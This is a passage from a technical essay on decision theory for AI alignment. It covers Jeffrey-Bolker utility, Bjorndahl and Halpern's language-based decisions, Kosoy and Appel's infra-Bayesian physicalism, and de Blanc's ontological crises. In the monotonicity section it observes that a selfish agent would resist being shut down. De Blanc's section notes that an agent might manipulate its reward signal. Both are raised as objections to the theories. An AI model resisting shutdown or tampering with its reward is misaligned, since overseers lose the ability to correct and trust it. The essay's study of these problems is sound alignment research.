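Broome's example is a swim with friends, which may or may not give you cramp. Suppose "I swim and get cramp" has a probability of 0.002 and a utility of −40, while "I swim without cramp" has a probability of 0.198 and a utility of 10. The utility of swimming is then

(0.002 · (−40) + 0.198 · 10) / 0.2 = 9.5.

The −40 is itself an average. If one cramp in twenty leads to drowning, with a utility of −800, and the others do no harm, with a utility of 0, the average is 0.05 · (−800) + 0.95 · 0 = −40. One could also divide drowning into more specific events.

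Bolker assumes that every possible event contains a more specific possible event, so no event describes a world completely. We could still reconstruct a world as an endless series of ever more specific events, but Demski doubts that the agent's utilities should come from a function on worlds built this way. The agent only has to assign utilities to events it can think about, and "there is a chair here" counts as an event just as much as any statement about quarks does.

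Bolker's axioms concern preferences alone, and he proves that suitable functions P and U exist for any preferences that satisfy them. One axiom is that if you prefer A to B, you rank "A or B" between them. Broome points out that this is much weaker than Independence, because A and B keep their own probabilities. Savage's theory also requires preferences over artificial gambles, including one where tomorrow's weather is fine if a coin lands heads, although no coin toss can affect the weather.

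Another axiom lets us tell from your preferences whether two equally good events are equally probable. Suppose A and B both have utility 10, and C has utility 0 and probability 0.1. If A has probability 0.3 and B has probability 0.1, then "A or C" has utility 3/0.4 = 7.5, while "B or C" has utility 1/0.2 = 5. You prefer "A or C" because A is more likely than B, and you would be indifferent if they were equally likely. The axiom says that if you are indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" for one C that is incompatible with A and B and better or worse than they are, you must be indifferent for every C that is incompatible with them.

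### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

Even a complete list of someone's preferences between events usually doesn't determine P and U. Set the zero of the utility scale at the event that is certain to happen. Bolker's uniqueness theorem then allows us to replace P and U with

P′ = P · (1 + cU) and U′ = U / (1 + cU),

for any number c that keeps 1 + cU above zero for every event. (We can also multiply U′ by any positive constant.) Here is an example with c = 1/2, for someone planning a picnic:

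| Tomorrow's weather | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 0.4 · ½ = 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Sun or cloud | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Cloud | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Anything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sun or rain | 0.6 | −0.33 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Cloud or rain | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −0.67 |
| Rain | 0.4 | −1.5 | 0.1 | −6 |

Both utility columns rank the events in the same order. We can say that this person thinks rain quite likely and mildly dislikes it, or that they think it unlikely and hate it. If the two pairs of functions are related in this way for every event, the person's preferences between events give us no reason to choose one description over the other.

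This is an exact form of Nesov's point that one can mix beliefs and values until it's unclear which is which. It also makes correcting people's beliefs without changing their values hard, because an AI that knew only this person's preferences couldn't tell whether they thought the chance of rain was 40% or 10%. It would need other evidence, such as what the person says about the weather.

The mixing never changes the probability of an event with utility 0, so we can still infer from someone's preferences what they believe about a coin toss that doesn't matter to them. If utilities are unbounded both above and below, c must be 0, so P is unique.

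Readers of Demski's post disagreed about whether they judge how likely a consequence is separately from how good it would be. One said that he did, and that accepting the theory seemed to require pretending otherwise. Another, deciding between a video game, some work and playing the piano, couldn't find a separate step in which he applied his values. When a game stopped appealing to him, it felt as if he had learned something about what playing it would be like.

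### The probability of an eventual press

If "I press the button some day" is an event, the agent can assign it a probability and revise the probability each day. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will do so on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. After n days without a press, its probability for an eventual press is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is 1/3 after one day and 1/5 after two. If an eventual press has utility 10 and never pressing has utility −10, the agent's expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3 after one day and −6 after two. The agent can calculate these values even though no program can compute the utility of every complete history.

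Such an agent would press the button at once, since that is worth 10. Its initial estimate of 1/4 for a press on the first day is therefore a poor prediction of its own behavior. Demski offers the example only to show that an agent can update such a preference coherently, and says the example doesn't address the logical difficulties behind the paradox.

Kosoy doubts that the calculation is usually so easy. Suppose someone chooses a program at random by tossing a coin for each bit, and a press occurs on day n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can compute the probability of a press on any given day, because a program can read at most n bits in n steps, so there are only finitely many cases to check. But the probability that a press ever occurs is the probability that a random program ever halts. No program can compute this number to arbitrary accuracy, since doing so would reveal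 which programs halt. Assigning utility to events doesn't help, because the utility of the event is just as hard to compute as that of the history.

In another thread, Demski defended a looser requirement. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of an eventual press is the sum of the probabilities for each day. Demski would not require this, because an agent that considers only finitely many events at a time can't enforce it. In Kosoy's example, the agent could then choose any convenient probability at least as high as the sum. But any excess would be the probability of a press that happens on no particular day, much like the program that halts only after a non-standard number of steps. The looser requirement also seems to depart from Bolker's theorem as Broome states it, which assumes that preferences are continuous and that any collection of incompatible events has a combined event.

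### Utility as a price

Jeffrey's theory treats logically equivalent descriptions as one event, so it can't represent an agent that hasn't noticed the equivalence. One commenter objected that people often revise their probabilities just by thinking, while the theory allows revision only on new evidence. Demski therefore prefers a version that uses logical induction, in which events become sentences and their probabilities become prices. The agent may revise its expectations of utility in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit.

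In this version, utility is what Garrabrant and colleagues call a logically uncertain variable, a definition that picks out one number, which the agent may be unable to calculate. Nesov's axioms for U are such a definition. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, the agent can derive an expected value from the probabilities it assigns to sentences. If "X is above 0", "X is above 1/4", "X is above 1/2" and "X is above 3/4" have probabilities 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, their average, 0.6, is an estimate of X. Finer divisions give better estimates. To rate an event, the agent does the same calculation with probabilities conditional on that event.

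A reader asked how a market could determine the utility of an event when there may be no correct answer. Demski suggested that traders could buy and sell shares in utility, which might pay out a little whenever the agent receives a reward. Even if the shares never paid anything, their price would stabilize, as the price of a collector's item does, and traders would still profit from any incoherence. Traders who disagreed about pulling a lever could buy shares conditional on the agent pulling it. Normally only the bets on the action taken would count, although people might also supply judgements about the action not taken.

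This doesn't guarantee that the agent ever presses the button. Suppose pressing it is worth 5 now and 10 once a certain program has halted, and never pressing it is worth −10. The program runs forever, but the agent's axioms can't prove this. A logical inductor's probability for "the program halts" might then stay near 0.9. As long as it does, waiting seems worth 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · (−10) = 8, more than the 5 from pressing now, so the agent waits forever and gets −10. No finite amount of evidence would show its belief to be false. Demski accepts that such agents are possible and regards them as a problem for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. People watching might want to shout at the agent to press the button, and he hopes a system could learn from such feedback.

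### Must the domain be microscopic?

Kosoy rejected the choice between microscopic physics and events. In her first comment on the post, she proposed that utility depend on the universe as described in whatever terms the utility function uses, such as people. When the agent learns about atoms, it adds them to its model of how people behave without changing its utility function.

Demski thought that this might make the agent too cautious. If it had no probabilities for what happens at small scales, it might fear that any strange experiment would destroy the world. Kosoy explained that the agent's starting beliefs would consist of various more detailed versions of the large-scale picture, so it wouldn't be completely ignorant about small things. Demski accepted this.

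Kosoy and Demski continued to disagree about whether human values have a fixed set of objects. Kosoy thought that caring about people means having a model of what a person is, with many adjustable parameters. She claimed only that something like this model exists, not that anyone could write it down. Demski asked about someone who values beautiful things even if nobody ever sees them. Kosoy found this too vague to assess because it doesn't say what counts as a thing, and she asked for a simpler example, such as an agent that wants diamonds.

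He then imagined trying to reconcile the values of a classical economist with those of a hippie. The two would describe the world in different terms, and neither averaging their views nor keeping only their common ground would reconcile them. Someone would have to work out philosophically how the values fit together, and might never finish. In that case there might be no final set of objects on which to define utility.

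Kosoy replied that Demski was combining a question about ideal agents with one about human beings. Humans are only partly coherent, and she saw no reason why a mathematical theory of rationality should predict how economists come to terms with hippies. She would describe people as having preferences that change over time and let an AI learn how they change. This is a reasonable way to separate the two questions, but the AI then has to decide which stage of a person's changing preferences to serve. Demski's approach at least has the advantage of representing that a person's values are unfinished.

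Kosoy also objected that discontinuous utility functions may leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose that pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth −10. Each day is better than the one before, so an agent that waits for the best day never presses. Her semicontinuity condition excludes this function. Demski replied that he wanted to include every preference that can't be exploited, so as not to rule out any that humans have. He would look for a policy with limited losses instead of the best policy, although he admitted that this is harder for utility than for beliefs. That seems acceptable in the example, since pressing on day 100 loses at most 0.01. But an agent can't apply this standard by checking each day whether it has lost much so far, because waiting one more day never looks like a loss.

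In her later review, Kosoy called the case for Jeffrey's theory weak. A complete proposal would have to specify the language of the events, explain how observations change their utilities, and prove that the resulting agent behaves well. She saw no such proof for logical induction either. She also considered Jeffrey's theory unnecessary, because she had since developed her own theory, which keeps a utility function and can handle changing physics.

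### Choices described in a language

*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) does specify a language. Because an agent may not think in terms of the states and outcomes that a theorist such as Savage would use, the paper starts from descriptions of actions and constructs the rest, including states and outcomes.

The language builds sentences from finitely many basic propositions using "and", "or" and "not". The action do(φ) makes the sentence φ true, and "if ψ then α else β" means carrying out action α if ψ is true and β otherwise. A government might compare do(the minimum wage is $15) with doing nothing. This description leaves open whether businesses will close or automate jobs, so the agent has to fill in the details with a selection function, which picks, for each state, the closest state in which φ is true. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker had used such functions to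 interpret sentences about what would have happened.

Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if an agent's preferences over actions satisfy four axioms, there are states, a selection function, probabilities π and utilities u such that the agent ranks actions by

Σ π(ω) · u(α(ω)), summed over all states ω,

where α(ω) is the state that action α produces from ω. One of the axioms implies Independence, so the theory is more demanding than Jeffrey's in this respect.

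The selection function comes from the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent is indifferent between do(the minimum wage is $15) and do(the minimum wage is $15 and unemployment rises), but not between the second action and do(the minimum wage is $15 and unemployment doesn't rise). The agent evidently expects unemployment to rise under the new wage, so the closest state with that wage is one where unemployment rises.

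The proof in *Language-based Decisions* constrains beliefs even less than Bolker's does. It starts with a single number for each combination of a starting state and an action, treats that number as probability times utility, and divides it by a probability to get the utility. The theorist can choose any probabilities, provided that no complete description of the starting state gets zero. If the number is 6, the starting state could have a probability of 0.5 and the result a utility of 12, or the probability could be 0.1 and the utility 60. For this to work, each constructed state must also record the starting state that the agent came from.

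Unlike Demski, Bjorndahl and Halpern define utility on complete states. They build each state from a complete list of which basic propositions are true, so the states are only as detailed as the language and don't have to describe quarks. This method doesn't work directly with infinitely many propositions, so they suggest replacing complete descriptions with sufficiently detailed ones, which would bring their theory closer to Jeffrey's.

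*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the theorem to plans with several steps, such as ringing a doorbell and then ringing again if nobody answers. Its main axiom requires the agent to treat logically equivalent sentences alike, but only equivalences that follow from "and", "or" and "not" count. "The 87,653rd digit of pi is odd" can therefore be a basic proposition, and the theory then allows states in which it is true and states in which it is false. An updateless agent needs both kinds of state while it is unsure of the digit. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) describes earlier work by Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass on games in which utility depends directly on language, and illustrates it with an example about surprise.

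### From events to policies

An updateless agent can use Jeffrey's theory if the events include statements about its own policy. Take Nesov's version of the counterfactual mugging, and suppose the agent initially gives "I would pay" a probability of 0.4, independently of the coin. By the averaging rule, the utility of this event is

(0.2 · (−100) + 0.2 · 10,000) / 0.4 = 4,950,

and the utility of "I would refuse" is 0. The same function gives −100 to "I would pay, and the coin landed tails" and 0 to "I would refuse, and the coin landed tails". After seeing tails, an agent that updates compares the second pair of events and refuses, while an updateless agent compares the first pair and pays. Jeffrey's theory supplies all four numbers but doesn't say which pair to compare, so UDT has to add that rule.

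UDT also needs the right probabilities for what happens under each policy, and the averaging rule uses conditional probabilities, which measure evidence. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins who think alike. You get 5 if both of you act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one of you acts nastily, that one gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose that, whichever way you act, your twin is 90% likely to do the same. Acting nicely then has a utility of 0.9 · 5 + 0.1 · 0 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a utility of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 7 = 1.6. Broome thinks you should still act nastily, because you don't influence your twin. He concludes that the theory measures how welcome a piece of news would be and doesn't tell you what to do.

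UDT agrees with the higher number if the twins run the same program. But conditional probabilities don't distinguish a shared program from an ordinary correlation. Suppose an agent believes that well-funded laboratories tend to build cautious agents. "My policy is cautious" is then good news about its laboratory's budget, although no choice of policy brings in money. For this reason, one of Demski's readers suspected that Jeffrey's framework assumes evidential decision theory. Demski thought this was fair, but pointed out that James Joyce, a prominent defender of causal decision theory, also favours the framework. One can take the utilities from Jeffrey and use a different method to determine the consequences of an action.

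Bolker's theory also assigns no utility to policies that the agent has ruled out, because events with zero probability aren't in its domain. An agent that has proved what it will do therefore can't rate the alternatives, whereas Dai's utility function covers the impossible runs that go with them. Using a logical inductor's prices as the probabilities again raises the problem of dividing one price by another when both approach zero.

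Selection functions look more promising, because do("S returns 0") produces a definite state even if S in fact returns 1. But under the obvious description of the mugging, the agent wrongly refuses to pay. This description compares the plan "if the coin landed tails then do(I pay) else do nothing" with doing nothing in either case. If the coin landed heads, both plans lead to the same state and so have the same utility. If it landed tails, paying only loses money. Representing Omega's prediction requires an action such as do("I am someone who would pay"), and the closest state in which this is true must be one where Omega has predicted it.

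The agent can't use Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem to find out whether that is the closest state, because the theorem derives closeness from the agent's existing preferences over actions. Decision theory usually starts from preferences in this way. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, observes that Savage and Jeffrey both treat preferences over uncertain acts as fundamental, and he develops an alternative that doesn't. An agent that hasn't yet decided whether to pay Omega has to start instead with what each policy would bring about, and form a preference between the policies from that.

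## Utility that depends on which computations are run

Kosoy preferred infra-Bayesian physicalism to Jeffrey's theory. She and Alexander Appel introduced it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). In this theory, an agent's utility depends on what programs output and on which of those outputs the physical world computes. It doesn't depend directly on what the world is made of, so the agent can change its mind about physics and keep the same utility function.

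### An observer with no special place

AIXI and similar models of an ideal agent treat the world as whatever produces the agent's observations. The laws of physics describe quantum fields, so an agent that observes through a camera, for example, has to add a "bridge rule" that translates those fields into pixels before it can predict its observations. Kosoy and Appel think this rule is probably longer than the laws themselves.

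This leads to strange beliefs. Suppose someone throws a towel over AIXI's camera. The hypothesis "physics is normal until every pixel goes black, and then the constants of nature change" is only slightly longer than the hypothesis that physics is always normal, because "every pixel is black" is a simple event in AIXI's terms. A physicist would reject the first hypothesis at once, because covering a camera is a complicated and unimportant event in terms of particles. AIXI also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favour the theory of evolution for explaining how thinking beings came to exist.

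An agent also needs a bridge rule for its values. If it wants paperclips and believes the world is made of quantum fields, it needs a rule for which field configurations count as paperclips, and that rule could contain equally silly exceptions. Kosoy's 2015 proposal added up the results of many translation programs. The new theory assigns value only to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states themselves.

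This also changes what the agent has to know at the start. The designer of Dai's agent has to list the worlds as programs, so every fact about them is mathematical. Kosoy and Appel's agent can be unsure about mathematics, physics, and how the two are connected.

### Beliefs about programs and physics

Let R be a finite set of programs and Σ a finite set of possible outputs. An assignment y gives every program in R an output from Σ. The set of all assignments, Γ, is one of the two sets that a hypothesis combines. With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four members: 00, 01, 10 and 11. At most one assignment is correct, but Γ contains the others as well, just as Dai's domain contains impossible histories. Even programs that never halt get an output, which is harmless according to Kosoy and Appel because nothing the agent observes can contradict it.

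The other set, Φ, contains the possible states of the physical universe, or its possible complete histories. Each hypothesis can have its own Φ, since one hypothesis might describe a universe made of atoms and another a universe made of tennis balls.

The agent's beliefs about Γ and Φ are imprecise. An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, treats none as more likely than another, and judges each policy by the worst result that any of them gives. Kosoy explained the motivation to Daniel Filan (2022) in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of his podcast. Suppose an agent sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a simple rule, but those on odd days behave in a way that none of the agent's hypotheses describes. A Bayesian who assumes that the odd bits are random may fail to learn the simple rule, but an agent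 whose set allows anything on odd days can still learn it. An agent facing Omega is in a similar position, because Omega simulates the agent, so the agent can't simulate Omega.

Formally, a contribution θ on Γ × Φ gives each pair (y, x) a weight of at least 0, and the weights sum to at most 1. A hypothesis Θ is a closed set of contributions that contains every mixture of its members and every contribution that is nowhere larger than one of its members. At least one member must sum to exactly 1. Kosoy and Appel use losses, which are lower for better results, instead of utilities. For a loss f between 0 and 1, the agent's estimate is

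Θ(f) = the maximum, over all θ in Θ, of Σ θ(y, x) · f(y, x).

### When the world runs a program

The physical world is running a program if the world would look different if the program output 1 instead of 0. Otherwise, nothing physical depends on the output, and we have no reason to say that the program is running.

The bridge transform makes this precise. It adds a set α of assignments to each pair (y, x). α contains the assignments that the physical world leaves open. If every assignment in α gives a program the same output, the world has settled that output, and the program is running. Br(Θ), the bridge transform of Θ, is the set of all contributions on triples (y, α, x) that meet two conditions:

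- they give weight only to triples in which y is in α;
- for every function s from Γ to Γ, if we replace each y with s(y), discard the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α, the result is a member of Θ.

The second condition says that if physics leaves several assignments open, we can exchange one for another without contradicting the hypothesis.

Suppose there is a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a screen that shows 0 or 1. The agent has no idea what the output is, so Θ allows every probability for it. If the screen always shows the output, α can't be {0, 1}. If it were, and the output and screen were both 0, the function that turns 0 into 1 would change the output to 1 while the screen still showed 0, which the hypothesis rules out. So α must be {0} or {1}, and the program is certainly running. If the screen instead shows the result of a fair coin toss, applying the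 same function to the output doesn't change the probability that the screen shows 0, so α can be {0, 1}.

If the screen shows the output with 80% probability and the wrong digit otherwise, the answer is in between. Whatever the output, there is at least a 20% chance of seeing 0 and at least a 20% chance of seeing 1. These overlaps sum to 0.4, so the screen behaves exactly like one that shows the output 60% of the time and the result of a coin toss 40% of the time. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability the bridge transform allows for "the program isn't running" always equals this total overlap.

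| The screen shows | Chance of 0 if the output is 0 | Chance of 0 if the output is 1 | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The output, with 20% errors | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| A coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An example with two programs shows why α is a set of assignments and not a list of running programs. Suppose a light is on if both programs have the same output, and off otherwise. If the light is on, α can be {00, 11}. Neither program is running by the definition above, since each could still output 0 or 1, but the state of the world determines that their outputs match.

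The construction fails with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the program outputs 0, and the screen shows a coin toss. If α were {0, 1}, meaning the program isn't running, we could exchange every 0 for a 1. But the hypothesis gives an output of 1 a probability of only 1%, so the probability that the program isn't running can be at most 1%, even though the screen doesn't depend on the program. Kosoy puts this informally by saying that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes.

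This raises the question of whether there is an objective fact about which programs are running. A program counts as running whenever a hypothesis assigns certainty to its output, and certainty seems to be a fact about the agent. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is a physical object, so once it has learned the output, something physical depends on that output. They leave open whether two agents would always agree about which programs are running.

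Utility doesn't depend on how many times the world runs a program. Kosoy defends this by asking Filan to imagine an AI on two servers in different rooms, then on two servers side by side, then on one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. There is no obvious point at which two copies become one. However, the theory can't represent the view that identical pain is worse when two people feel it than when one does.

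### The loss function and its domain

The agent's loss function has the type

L: elΓ → ℝ, where elΓ = {(y, α) : α ⊆ Γ and y is in α}.

The loss function takes the outputs of all the programs and the set of assignments of outputs to programs that physics leaves open, and returns a real number. With one program that outputs 0 or 1, the domain has four members, and with two such programs it has 32. The physical state x isn't an input, so agents with different physical theories can have the same loss function.

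Dai's utility function takes a list of execution histories, one for each program. If the list and the histories are finite, we can write such a function in Kosoy and Appel's form by including in R programs that print the histories piece by piece. The utility function then reads the histories from y and ignores α. But the programs on Dai's list are all worlds, and each of them can affect utility, whereas R can contain any programs, and α can determine which of them matter. For example, an agent can care about a simulated person if something in the physical world runs the simulation, and not care otherwise.

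Kosoy and Appel show how to convert some goals into this form. For an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life, a stretch of a game counts as real if the world determines the state of every cell in it. The agent's loss is the loss of the best real stretch, assuming the worst about how the game continues, so other games that go badly make no difference. For an agent that wants diamonds, the relevant programs simulate a theory of physics in which one can define diamonds, although Kosoy and Appel don't know how to do this if the theory involves chance.

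Under this loss function, a simulation is as good as the real thing. Filan asked about a quantum world containing a computer that simulates classical physics, and a classical world containing a computer that simulates quantum physics. Kosoy agreed that the loss function can't really distinguish them. It also can't express a preference for chairs if the world is fundamentally classical and sofas if it is quantum. She finds it liberating not to have to worry about whether we live in a simulation, but accepts that others may object.

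A selfish agent's loss function refers to its own program, G. The world runs G on the input "I am in a red room" if the world would look different depending on what G returns on that input. The agent can want the world to run G on inputs in which it is taking a nice bath, but it can't prefer one copy to another if both receive the same input, because they are a single computation. In the 2021 version, it also cares only about its best-off copy. In the earlier case, A can push a button and suffer for one hour, or refrain and let B suffer for two. The agent is indifferent because one of them suffers and the other doesn't either way, so the best-off copy has no pain.

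### Choosing a policy

The agent is updateless, so it evaluates each policy π using its original beliefs. It applies the bridge transform to every hypothesis, drops the physical states, and averages the results using the prior weights. It then keeps only the contributions consistent with following π and finds the worst case, which is the contribution with the highest value of Σ θ(y, α) · L(y, α). It chooses the policy for which this value is lowest.

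This calculation doesn't divide by the probability of the agent's own action, so it avoids the 0/0 that can arise with conditional probability. But the agent must not have a precise probability for what it will do. If it gave some action a probability of 1%, the contributions consistent with that action would sum to at most 0.01. The action's expected loss would then be tiny, and the agent would choose whichever action it considered least likely. Its beliefs about its own program therefore have to allow every output.

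Kosoy and Appel considered treating a policy as UDT does, as a supposition about what G returns on every input, but rejected this because someone might run G with false memories. An agent that took responsibility for those runs could never trust its memory, and so could never learn anything for certain. Under their definition, which they call tentative, a policy governs the agent's response to a history only if the world has run G at every earlier stage of that history and G chose the actions the history records. The computer on which the agent tests other programs must also have worked correctly.

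Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory gives a selfish agent's policies the same losses as an ordinary model of agent and environment, provided that what the agent would do in situations that don't arise makes no difference. This condition excludes the counterfactual mugging. If Omega predicts by running G, a selfish agent may count the simulated request for $100 as one of its own experiences. They suggest that this may not matter if Omega stops the simulation afterwards, because the simulated agent would then not be the best-off copy.

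### More computation is never worse

In the coin-toss example, α can be {0, 1}, so the program might not be running. But α can also be {0}. Exchanging 0 for 1 would then take us outside α, so we would discard the triple and have nothing to check against the second condition. In general, whenever the bridge transform allows a set α, it also allows every subset of α that contains y. The agent can therefore never be certain that a program isn't running, though it can be certain that one is.

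Kosoy and Appel give a reason for this: as physical theories improve, a more detailed description could reveal programs that a coarser one missed. A description in terms of tennis balls leaves out atoms, and one in terms of quantum fields might leave out something smaller. Kosoy told Filan, as an example, that things below the level of quantum fields may encode large numbers of suffering people.

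This limits the agent's values because it always considers the worst case. Suppose L is 1 if a certain program runs and 0 if it doesn't. The program might be running whatever the agent does, so the worst case is always 1, and the agent has no reason to prevent it. The agent might as well have a loss function that satisfies the monotonicity principle:

if α ⊆ β, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, β).

A smaller set leaves less open and so generally means that more programs are running. The principle therefore says that running more programs can never make things worse. If a designer writes a loss function that violates it, the agent behaves as if the loss of each situation were the highest loss of any situation in which at least the same programs run. For example, let H be a program that simulates a happy life and S one that simulates a miserable life:

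| Programs running | Loss the designer wrote | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| H only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| S only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The designer thinks running S alone is much worse than running nothing, and that adding S to H is a serious harm. The agent is indifferent in both cases, so it would run S for any small benefit.

It follows that destroying everything is always the worst possible outcome, and that creating another world, cut off from ours, is never bad. For a selfish agent, nothing is worse than death, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. Most people disagree with all of this. They think some lives contain so much suffering that it would be better if nobody lived them, and they would want an AI to avoid simulating such lives.

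Kosoy and Appel offered four possible replies. They found it most plausible that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists, since evolution didn't require us to think of our minds as just another part of nature. This may explain why we have the forbidden preferences, but an AI meant to serve us would still have to represent them. Kosoy and Appel also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that we should accept the consequences.

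Finally, they suggest that nobody can be certain what follows death, so an agent will give some probability to an afterlife, and death will no longer look like the worst case. Someone who would rather die than suffer might then not fully believe that death is the end. They say similar reasoning applies to unselfish preferences. But someone who wants to prevent a stranger's torture seems to object to the torture itself, whatever they believe happens after death.

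They also argued that the practical harm might be small. An AI that acted on the monotonic version of its user's loss function would go wrong if it had to choose between the end of everything and an even worse future, but something must already have gone badly wrong by then. It could also go wrong by creating several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible. They saw little incentive for this unless the AI had to compromise between users, in which case it might create a separate world to suit each one. One user's world could then contain things that another considers atrocities. About a year later, Kosoy still called the principle the strongest objection to the theory and said every solution she knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

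### A version without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) presents a version without the restriction and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The loss function is still defined on elΓ, but hypotheses can now be directly about pairs (y, α). A commenter on the 2021 post had asked what the physical states were for, since they drop out before the agent calculates its loss, and Kosoy had conceded that it might be possible to do without them.

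A hypothesis of the new kind must treat every assignment in α as possibly correct. If it allows the pair (1, {1, 2, 3}), it must also allow (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). An agent therefore can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the world has computed it, such as a calculator or 63 objects arranged in a 7-by-9 rectangle.

Physical theories are still a convenient source of such hypotheses. Ogren defines a "conservative" bridge transform, which keeps only the original transform's contributions whose sets α are as large as possible, then adds what the new definition of a hypothesis requires. In effect, it assumes a program isn't running unless the physics requires it to be. For the screen that shows a coin toss, α is now always {0, 1}, so the program certainly isn't running. For the screen with 20% errors, the program has a 60% chance of running, whereas the original transform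 allowed anything from 60% to 100%. The agent can now act on the designer's losses for H and S, and a selfish agent can care about all of its copies.

Kosoy and Appel had already considered keeping only the largest sets, but worried that this would conflict with the way hypotheses improve, and so make it harder for agents to learn. Ogren confirms the conflict with a small example. There is one program, with output 1 or 2, and only one physical state, so nothing physical can depend on the output. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the only possibility under the conservative transform is that the program isn't running. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the only possibility is that the program is running. Learning the output has therefore introduced a new possibility, when it should only rule possibilities out.

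The example also shows that the new transform can make an agent confident without evidence. An agent that has no idea how computation and physics are connected concludes that they aren't connected at all. With the original transform, the agent had no assurance that a suffering person wasn't hidden below the level of quantum fields, whereas with the new one it assumes that there isn't one. This is closer to how people think, but the agent couldn't have learned it.

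An agent that dislikes certain computations may also avoid finding things out. Ogren considers it an advantage that such an agent would predict someone's suffering with rough estimates rather than simulate it in detail. He admits that this could interfere with learning, and suggests letting the agent ignore such harms when they occur on a single trusted computer.

### Proofs and conjectures

Kosoy and Appel prove three basic properties of the original transform: ignoring α always gives back the original hypothesis, narrowing a hypothesis never adds possibilities, and the transform is continuous when the sets are finite. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a valid hypothesis, and that every valid hypothesis arises from some joint belief about computation and physics. Nobody has shown that either transform is the only reasonable one. Ogren proposes looking for a list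 of properties that only one transform satisfies.

Other parts are still incomplete. The 2021 definitions cover only finite sets and a fixed number of time steps, and the agent has no specific prior, though Kosoy expects that the universal prior could be adapted. She also told Filan that the theory could resolve the confusion about quantum mechanics, though she called this work very preliminary. In her account, the universe measures every quantity at once, with the usual probabilities for each one and complete uncertainty about how they are correlated. Several of the later proofs depend on the monotonicity principle, so it isn't clear how much of the account still holds in the new version.

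The most important conjecture is that these agents can learn. Kosoy expects, roughly, that if an agent can discover which universe it is in through an experiment that sacrifices little utility, it will do about as well as if it had known from the start. Kosoy and Appel did not prove this in 2021, and neither did Ogren in 2025. Ogren calls the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. The argument that physicalist agents should learn faster than AIXI because they don't need bridge rules is therefore still informal.

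## Translating human values into a mathematical domain

Dai's agent needs a utility function on the runs of programs, and Kosoy and Appel's agent needs a loss function on computations. People want things like food, friendship and freedom from pain, and nobody knows how to state these in either form. Better mathematical intuition wouldn't solve this problem, because an agent that could foresee every consequence of its choices would still need to know which consequences were good.

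Dai's own examples avoid the difficulty. His program for the counterfactual mugging keeps the agent's balance in a variable, which the utility function can read. A program that simulated our universe from its basic laws would have no variable for money. Its run would be a vast list of numbers describing fields or particles, and banknotes would be patterns in that list. In *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT*, Slepnev points out how hard it would be to recognise people, or even paperclips, in the run of "an arbitrary physics program". The utility function has to handle arbitrary physics because an updateless agent has preferences about all its possible worlds from the start. A paperclip detector written for quantum fields would be useless in a world made of classical particles, and the agent may have to consider both.

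### From an old model of the world to a new one

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc studied what happens when an agent replaces its model of the world. Suppose an agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's goal may no longer be well defined in terms of what it now thinks exists.

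Defining utility on the agent's observations would avoid such crises, since the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because a designer usually cares about the agent's effect on its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for that effect, and the agent might manipulate the signal.

He prefers to translate the utility function. Let U give a utility to each state of the old model, and let φ turn each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state s is then

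U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summed over all old states r.

To find φ, de Blanc considers only models with finitely many hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent makes an observation with probabilities that depend on the current state. Let T₀ˣ be the old model's table of transition probabilities for action x, and A₀ its table of observation probabilities. T₁ˣ and A₁ are the corresponding tables for the new model. De Blanc adds a second map φ⁻¹, from old states to new ones, which doesn't have to be an exact inverse of φ.

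Each model should be able to simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, for instance, one should be able to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. De Blanc therefore looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹),

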